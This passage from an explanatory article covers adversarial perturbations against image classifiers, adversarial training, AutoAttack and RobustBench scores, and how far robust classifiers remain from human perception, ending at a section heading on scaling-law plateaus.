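# The most robust image classifiers and how far they remain from human perception

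## Adversarial perturbations, robust training and the comparison with people

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "container ship". Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. They do very well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can compute a change to a picture, called an *adversarial perturbation*, that is too small for people to notice and yet makes the network give a wrong answer. Researchers have spent more than a decade training networks to withstand such changes, with partial success. It is harder to establish how close the most resistant networks have come to human perception, because a network can withstand perturbations without sorting images into classes the way people do.

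In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda to fool the network GoogLeNet. They shifted each colour value by 0.007 on the network's own scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda and the altered copy a gibbon, though people can't tell the two apart. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that observers find no meaningful structure in the added pattern even when it is magnified until visible.

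Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had reported the effect in deep networks a year earlier and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich".

### Why small changes are enough

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used test set with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually crop its photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The classifier divides this space into regions belonging to different classes, and the surfaces between the regions are its *decision boundaries*. An adversarial perturbation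 is a small change that moves an image across a decision boundary where people would see no change of class.

Small changes to each pixel value can add up to a large change in a classifier's score because an image has so many values. Goodfellow and colleagues analysed the simplest case, a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker shifts each value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the score, and the total increase is ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 1/255 on an ImageNet image, the increase is about 590 times m. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the score would typically change by only about 1.5 times m, assuming all weights are the same size. Networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow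 and colleagues argued that they behave nearly linearly over short distances, and an attack based on that assumption worked.

Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

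### Budgets, threat models and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes count as small. The *L∞ norm* of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. The *L2 norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use.

The norm and budget are part of the *threat model*, the stated rules of the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these rules into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may aim for any wrong answer or for a particular one (a targeted attack). The usual assumption is the *white-box* setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters.

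*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It equals one minus the robust error, which Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define in essence as

$$\text{robust error}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

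Here f is the classifier, x a test image, y its label and δ a perturbation. The term in braces is 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because the formula takes the maximum over perturbations, one successful perturbation is enough to count the image as an error. The robust error is the average over all test images.

Random testing would be a poor substitute for finding this maximum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

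Robust accuracy is in general intractable to calculate exactly, though, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images still classified correctly. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. The usual attacks are a fixed set of four called AutoAttack, which Croce and colleagues use to rank classifiers on a public leaderboard. Swin-L is one of four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, it has a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3% at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

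### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss L, a number that rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. *Adversarial training* perturbs each training image first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one problem with two nested parts:

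$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization looks for the perturbation that most damages the network as it currently stands. The outer minimization then changes the parameters so that this perturbation does less damage. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe, which counts pixel values from 0 to 255 and sets an L∞ budget of 8, one round goes as follows:

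1. Take a batch of training images and shift their values at random within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original. A value that began at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108.
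5. Go back to step 2 until the images have taken seven steps.
6. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

The loop from step 2 to step 5 is called *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Despite the name, the attacker moves up the gradient, because the aim is to increase the loss. Each step is $x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$, where α is the step size and Π is the projection that pulls the image back within the allowed limit.

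PGD might miss the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, which suggests that other attacks using the same gradients would rarely do much better. They also trained networks at a large perturbation budget using one big step instead of several small ones, which takes less computation. These networks accurately classified images perturbed that way but had no resistance to PGD.

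With the full recipe, their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for a similar network without adversarial training. Besides lowering clean accuracy, adversarial training takes more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts a training step with the now common ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

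Mądry and colleagues illustrate the effect with dots of two colours separated by a straight line. Each dot stands for an image, and a small square around it contains every version of that image within the L∞ budget. The straight line cuts through some of the squares, so an attack can move those images across it. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend a good deal, so a robust model needs more capacity than an ordinary one. When the researchers used PGD training on very small networks, the networks gave the same answer for every image.

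The formula contains no term for human perception. It rewards a constant answer inside each square but does not specify where the boundary runs outside the squares. Reznik and colleagues therefore say that adversarial training provides stability in a narrow sense, and they treat agreement between human and model boundaries as something to test separately.

### Putting the budgets on one scale

The leaderboard follows Croce and colleagues' convention, with budgets of L∞ 8/255 or L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. Experiments with people often use other values. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, trained their main robust network at an L2 budget of 3 and showed people ImageNet pictures with perturbations ranging beyond L2 30.

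If an attacker changes all n values in an image by the full ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n. For CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, an ε of 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74. For ImageNet, where n is 150,528, an ε of 4/255 gives 6.1. Dividing an L2 length by √n gives the root-mean-square change per value, a kind of average size. For ImageNet, an L2 length of 30 is a root-mean-square change of 0.077, or about 20/255.

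| Image and budget | Greatest L2 length | Greatest root-mean-square change per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet, L2 3 | 3 | 2/255 |
| ImageNet, L2 30 | 30 | 20/255 |

A perturbation of L2 30 is about five times as long as the longest that the ImageNet leaderboard allows, and ten times the budget at which Gaziv and colleagues trained that network. Researchers call perturbations of both sizes "small". Gaziv and colleagues have reason to call 30 small, because they put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130 and estimate that *random* changes of up to 30 leave people's answers stable. But a deliberately chosen change can alter what people see even when it is shorter. Tramèr and colleagues show an edit of L2 19 that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple.

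The two norms also permit different kinds of change, and two perturbations of equal L2 length may not be equally visible. An L∞ limit of 4/255 prevents any single pixel from changing visibly, while under an L2 limit of 30 the attacker could turn 300 pixels from black to white, a patch of roughly 17 × 17, without changing the rest of the image.

### The human label and two kinds of error

Benchmarks score an attacked image against the dataset label of the original test image. The *human label* is the class that people assign to the image after the attack. The two labels usually match. Croce and colleagues rely on perturbation budgets meant to keep them the same. Elsayed and colleagues explicitly assume that a small perturbation can't change the true class, so they count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean image.

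A drawing can show what happens when the assumption fails. A dot represents a photograph of a dog, and a circle of radius ε surrounds it. A solid line marks where people stop seeing a dog, and a dashed line marks where the model stops classifying the image as "dog". If the dashed line is closer to the dot, the images between the lines produce *sensitivity errors*, in which the model gives another label although people still see a dog. If the dashed line is farther away, they produce *invariance errors*, in which the model still gives the label "dog" although people see something else, such as a cat.

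Adversarial training pushes the dashed line out of the circle, which removes sensitivity errors and does no harm as long as the solid line also stays outside. Where the solid line cuts through the circle, adversarial training creates invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues, who drew the original diagram and later produced such errors in robust digit classifiers, argue that no choice of ε avoids both problems. The distance to the nearest image of a different class varies from picture to picture, and a change that preserves an image's class can be larger than one that alters it.

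Finding a distance measure that always places images of the same human class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the recognition problem itself. Anyone who had such a measure could label any new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Benchmark scores handle the four possible outcomes like this:

| | People still see the original class | People now see another class |
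|---|---|---|
| **Model keeps its answer** | Agreement, scored as correct | Invariance error, scored as correct |
| **Model changes its answer** | Sensitivity error, scored as wrong | Possible agreement, scored as wrong |

An *invalid adversarial image* is an attacked picture in which people no longer see the class it is scored against. They may see another class or nothing recognizable. Bartoldson and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 horse that people no longer see as a horse after AutoAttack. Robust accuracy measures agreement with people only to the extent that such images are rare. Researchers have to measure how often these images occur at a given perturbation budget.

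### Unequal access to networks and people

PGD needs a gradient, which anyone with a network's parameters can compute for all 150,528 input values at once and recompute after every step. There is no way to compute this gradient for a person, so, as Gaziv and colleagues write, "we cannot perform white box attacks on the human visual system".

Some attacks need no gradient, but they require many evaluations of candidate images. Reznik and colleagues built their test images with a gradient-free optimizer that tries 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, so a single run can take 11,000 evaluations. That is more than the 10,080 judgments that the 60 people in their experiment gave in total, spread over 1,008 finished images.

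Experimenters therefore compute a perturbation on some network and show people the result, hoping it will *transfer*. To make transfer more likely, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, gave each an extra first layer that imitates how the eye blurs images away from the centre of gaze, allowed pixel values to change by up to 32/255, and showed each picture for about a fifteenth of a second. The images influenced people's choices. If they had not, that would have been weak evidence that people are robust, because the perturbations were fitted to networks rather than to people.

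Testing a network with perturbations computed from other networks shows how weak this kind of test is. Mądry and colleagues tested their robust CIFAR-10 network, which has 87.3% clean accuracy, with a seven-step PGD attack from several sources. Perturbations computed from the network's own gradients cut accuracy to 50.0%, while those from an independently trained copy cut it only to 64.2%. Accuracy stayed at 86.0% when the perturbations came from a copy without adversarial training. An experimenter who had only this last set of images would conclude that the network was almost immune to the attack.

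Experimenters always have to test people on images perturbed to fool networks. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues called the gap in robustness between humans and machines "astonishingly large", with a footnote on time-limited viewers. Salvatore and colleagues still hold that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, but they add a more careful claim, "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". Transfer experiments can support only this second claim. They neither show nor rule out that people have hidden weaknesses at the perturbation budgets used on leaderboards. Human accuracy on transferred images is therefore an upper bound on human robustness, and probably a much looser one than AutoAttack gives for a network.

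To make the comparison fairer, Gaziv and colleagues compare people with a surrogate, a second network of the same design trained from a different random start, so that both face perturbations computed on another network. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label the images that had fooled their best classifier, to test whether the images were still valid. They caution that these scores do not show how well the same people would do if someone could attack them directly.

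## Benchmark scores of the most robust classifiers

A robust accuracy score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated scores to two weaknesses in PGD, the attack most researchers were using. One is the step size, which researchers have to choose and can get badly wrong for a given model. The other is the loss that PGD is designed to increase.

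That loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class y. The network computes its probabilities from raw class scores called *logits*, written z, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0. Every term in the gradient then nearly vanishes, the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the classifier's answers. Researchers call such effects *gradient masking*, because the attack fails for lack of a useful gradient even though a damaging perturbation may lie well within the budget. When Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 defence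 using the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 89.5%. With a different loss, it fell to zero.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was a fixed set of attacks with no settings to tune:

1. **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It runs for 100 steps, starting with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image found.
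2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a loss that rescaling the logits can't affect. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest on the original image.
3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine target classes.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradient at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that help.

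The loss in the second attack is the *difference of logits ratio*. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-z_y}{a-c},$$

where w is the highest logit of any wrong class, and a and c are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by the same constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the constant cancels.

Croce and colleagues run the four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Using different attacks matters because a defence may stop one but not another. One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.3%, which the attacks reduced to 79.7%, 41.2%, 40.7% and 48.0% when run separately and to 40.2% when combined.

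Croce and Hein tried the set of attacks on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One defence fell from a published 66.9% to 26.9%. Models with adversarial training lost much less accuracy than most others, and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only three points.

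### Upper bounds and adaptive attacks

Like any attack, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A lower bound needs a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. For one small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, such proofs cover 32.24% of the test images, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most models the provable bounds are far below the attack results, and Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of the ranking.

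The leaderboard, RobustBench, deals with the looseness of the upper bound in two ways. Its organisers admit only classifiers with generally non-zero gradients, no random components and no optimization loop during classification, because defences that break these rules often just make gradients harder to use. They also publish a second column, "best known robust accuracy", for results from *adaptive attacks*, which are designed against a particular defence.

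Square Attack uses less information about the model than the other three attacks in AutoAttack, so it should not do better than they do. In one early case, however, it lowered a network's accuracy by more than 10 points after the others had finished, which was a symptom of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The network's original paper had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

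The warning does not catch everything. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took networks that other groups had already trained adversarially, froze their parameters and inserted a small operation before each activation function (the simple nonlinear step between layers). If an internal value of the network, or feature, is close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. Otherwise the feature passes through unchanged. The idea was that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but can be exploited by an attacker. Applied to the best CIFAR-10 network, the operation raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a record, and barely changed clean accuracy.

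Inside the band around the average, however, the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues noted this themselves as an obstacle to training with the operation in place. It is an obstacle to gradient attacks as well. The usual way around it is to run the network forward as it is and substitute a smoother function when computing the gradient, a technique called *backward pass differentiable approximation*. With that change, the two APGD attacks cut the record to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the network without the added operation. The other records went the same way:

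| Benchmark | Original network | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, RobustBench's figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

These results don't establish that MeanSparse makes networks weaker, because the original networks' scores are also upper bounds and the differences between the first and last columns are under a point. But the improvement of about two points under AutoAttack was due to a failure of the attack. MeanSparse still ranks first in the AutoAttack column.

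### The standings in 2026

RobustBench's CIFAR tables as they stood in April 2026, and the ImageNet and L2 lists that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, as of May 2026, have these leaders by best known robust accuracy:

| Benchmark | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that attacks overturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
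| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with the MIMIR method | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |

WideResNets are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Swin-L is a vision transformer, which compares patches of the image with one another. CIFAR-100 has tiny images like those in CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. The last column is the drop from clean to robust accuracy, divided by clean accuracy. This is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong once they are attacked.

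Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 leader with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' network, published in 2018, scores 44.04% on the same table, and an ordinary WideResNet scores 0%. Successive leaders reached 59.5% in 2019, 65.9% in 2020 and 70.7% in 2023. They all used variants of adversarial training, with larger networks and more data. An attacker who can shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 can still make the best network misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right.

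The ImageNet ranking is less certain than it looks with scores given to two decimal places. Croce and colleagues specify 5,000 images for scoring ImageNet models, and the leader is 0.12 points, or six images, ahead of an earlier Swin-L at 59.56%. Reznik and colleagues list that Swin-L at 62.3%, from a different sample of 1,000 images. They also list a robust ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, at 60.1%, compared with 58.48% on the leaderboard. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 1.5 points. Sampling alone could produce gaps of this size, so a one-point difference between models tested on different images means very little.

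A leaderboard also contains only what researchers submit. *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's July 2026 survey of all 186 robust models on four RobustBench tables, noted that the newest dated from 2024. At least one stronger published model is missing from RobustBench's ImageNet table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes AdvXL, a billion-parameter network with a robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11 points above the listed leader.

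### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but seldom report what an ordinary network of the same kind would have scored. Bunzel subtracted several reference scores from each robust model's clean accuracy, including those of the best publicly reported ordinary classifier and an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to a similar ordinary network | Mean gap to the best ordinary network |
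|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 points | −12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 points | −29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |

The gap to similar networks is the better estimate of how much robust training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers also differ in design and sometimes in training data. The estimate is still approximate because, for about half the models, Bunzel found no published score for the exact design and used the score of a related design. If only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, while the two CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly. All the ImageNet matches were exact.

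Averages over many years understate the clean accuracy of the current leaders. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7%, about six points below the best ordinary classifier at 99.5%. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9%, 13 points below the best ordinary classifier at 91.0%.

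Some groups combine a robust network with an ordinary one to recover part of the accuracy that robust networks lose on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, one such combination, MixedNUTS, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. This is almost eight points higher than the leader on unaltered images and less than one point lower under attack. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.

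The labels on unaltered test images are more or less human judgments, so lower accuracy on these images means more disagreement with people on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training removes many disagreements on slightly altered versions of a photograph but usually adds some on the unaltered photographs.

### Other norms, budgets and kinds of damage

All these scores use the same norm and perturbation budget as the model's training. People don't train against a particular norm, so it matters whether a model is also robust under other norms.

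Some robustness carries over to types of attack not used in training. AdvXL was trained only against L∞ perturbations, yet it beat the previous best L∞-trained models by about 14 points on L2 attacks and 13 points on L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Architecture also affects how well robustness carries over. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared transformers with convolutional networks and replaced the first layer of each, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. The modified ConvNeXt resisted L∞ attacks best, but the modified transformer's robustness carried over best to other threat models, so ranking by L∞ score alone would put the wrong model first for some purposes.

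Defended models do much worse when the attacker can choose among many kinds of perturbation. *MultiRobustBench*, by Dai and colleagues, tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to the summary in *Auto-ART* (2026), the models performed worse than random guessing when each had to withstand the worst of the attacks. This result depends heavily on the strength of the strongest attacks, since an attacker allowed large enough changes can replace the whole image.

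Models also differ in how fast their accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, which can't be seen from a single published score. Croce and Hein tested JEM-10, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to model images as well as label them. Its accuracy was 48.0% at L∞ 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255.

Classifiers can also be tested on ordinary image damage, where no attacker is choosing the worst case. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. An ordinary WideResNet averages 73.5% accuracy on it. A larger WideResNet with L∞ adversarial training gets 82.8%, and one with L2 training gets 88.2%, although methods aimed at corruptions do better still, up to 92.8%. But adversarially trained networks can do much worse in fog. In Croce and colleagues' demonstration with 1,000 images in the heaviest fog, the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly,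 while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which is a large change by either norm, and training against small changes evidently didn't help these networks handle it.

One WideResNet trained against L∞ attacks scores 36.1% on the corrupted version of ImageNet, below the 39.5% of an ordinary ResNet-50 (an older convolutional network). The robust model was also less accurate on clean images, so some of the gap was present without corruption.

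### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a method meant to both raise benchmark scores and bring networks closer to human vision. Without adversarial training, the paper reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255. With a little adversarial training, the reported scores rose to about 78% and 51%, well above the leaderboard's best.

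Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier imitates how people look at things. The eye makes constant small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution, so a person recognises an object from many slightly different views. The classifier takes four copies of each image, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and then scaled back up. Each copy gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes of contrast and colour, and the network classifies the whole stack at once.

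The second ingredient came from an observation about layers. An attack that makes a network answer "car" to a picture of a dog doesn't fully fool the intermediate layers, whose contents still point mostly to "dog". So Fort and Lakshminarayanan drew a separate prediction from each of several layers and combined them by a rule they called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's class scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer can dominate by shouting.
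2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest that any layer gives it, so that no class can win on one layer's enthusiasm.
3. For each class, take the median across layers, or the k-th highest score.

An attacker has to fool several layers at once. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried this, the changes to the image looked to them like features of the target class, whereas perturbations against ordinary networks look like noise. They proposed that if attacks on a model typically make sense to people, the model will also be robust. If that were right, the altered images would be evidence of something closer to human perception, independent of the benchmark score.

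Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, including Croce and Hein, who had built AutoAttack, soon challenged the score in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). They argued that the random noise and the combining rule caused severe gradient masking. Randomness makes the gradient differ from one run to the next, which is why RobustBench bars it, and under CrossMax the layer that decides a class can change during the attack. Using standard techniques for attacking such defences, the group reduced robust accuracy to a small fraction of the claimed values.

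Fort replied in 2025 with *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He found that the attack code let perturbations exceed the 8/255 budget, in some cases by a factor of 20. He reported that the defence kept a non-trivial part of its robustness when perturbations stayed within the budget. He added that some attacks within the budget changed what people saw in the picture, which he took as a reason to reconsider how the field measures robustness.

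The error was real, but correcting it did not restore the original claim. The revised version of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives robust accuracies of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255. These are above the zero of an undefended network but far below the scores of the best adversarially trained models. The result also counts against the proposed link between meaningful attacks and robustness, since attacks on this model looked meaningful but the model was not very robust. An attack that follows a masked gradient may produce attractive images, while a stronger attack finds unattractive ones that fool the model.

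A better attack doesn't address Fort's remark about what people saw. The pictures Fort described would be invalid adversarial images, which the benchmark counts as failures of the model. Finding out how common they are requires people to judge the attacked images.

### What robust accuracy leaves out

RobustBench's budgets cover a small region around each test image. On ImageNet, the largest permitted change is less than a twentieth of the typical distance between two photographs. Robust accuracy measures performance only within that region, but the model must also draw its boundaries somewhere in the space between photographs. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient".

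Within the region, the score depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Mistaking a wolf for a husky counts the same as mistaking it for a teapot, though a person might make the first error. Two models with equal scores may also fail on quite different pictures.

Robust accuracy is also based on the assumption that people would give every image in the region the same label. Suppose this is false for 5% of test images, each of which has some version within the budget that people would assign to another class. A classifier that agreed with people about every possible image would change its answer on those versions, so its robust accuracy could not exceed 95%. A model could score higher only by keeping its original answer on some images where people would change theirs. Above 95%, a better score would therefore mean worse agreement with human perception, and the actual limit cannot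 be determined from the leaderboard's own data.

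## Experiments on whether scale closes the gap

Researchers can estimate the limit on robust accuracy by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitting a curve called a *scaling law* to the results, and extending it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255. The curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, which is also about where they put human performance. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their own record model took a little over 10²¹.

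### The CIFAR-10 scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used synthetic images from three generators. Nearly all the networks saw each image only once, so the results show the effect of adding new images.

They also varied the quality of the images, mostly by running one generator for fewer steps. They measured quality by the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID. To compute it, one passes the real and the synthetic images through a fixed network, which turns each image into a list of features, and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the two sets:

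$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_s\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same means and covariances. The seven quality levels ran from 35.54 down to 1.65. FID compares whole collections, so it can't detect a single picture of a cat labeled "dog".

For each trained network, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the test images with 40 steps of PGD and recorded the loss. They used the TRADES loss, which adds the ordinary loss on clean images to a penalty for answering differently on the attacked ones. Their main formula for it is

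$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data. E' is the *irreducible* loss, which would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images of the same quality. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, with the other two quantities depending on image quality:

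$$E'=0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},\qquad B'=9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}.$$

Poor images therefore raise the floor and also shrink the part of the loss that more data can remove.

For the largest network, trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, for a total loss of 0.73. The last term, more than three-quarters of the total, is irreducible according to the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss (L) to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. The line fits those networks closely (R² = 0.98) and gives an accuracy of 71% for this one.

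### Better use of the same computation

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size (N) and amount of data (D). One training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual 6 × N × D for language models. It takes more because it includes an attack on every training image and reuses each convolutional filter across the image. With good data, it is best to increase N and D at nearly the same rate.

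By this standard, the previous record holder, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.59%. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples, some of them repeats, and reached 73.71%, the highest score in the CIFAR-10 table. The formula predicts about 73.7% for a network and dataset of that size, but that figure is for the PGD attack, which usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack, so the prediction was off by roughly a point. That is a small error for a run that used about six times the computation of the largest run used to fit the formula.

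### How firm the 90% plateau is

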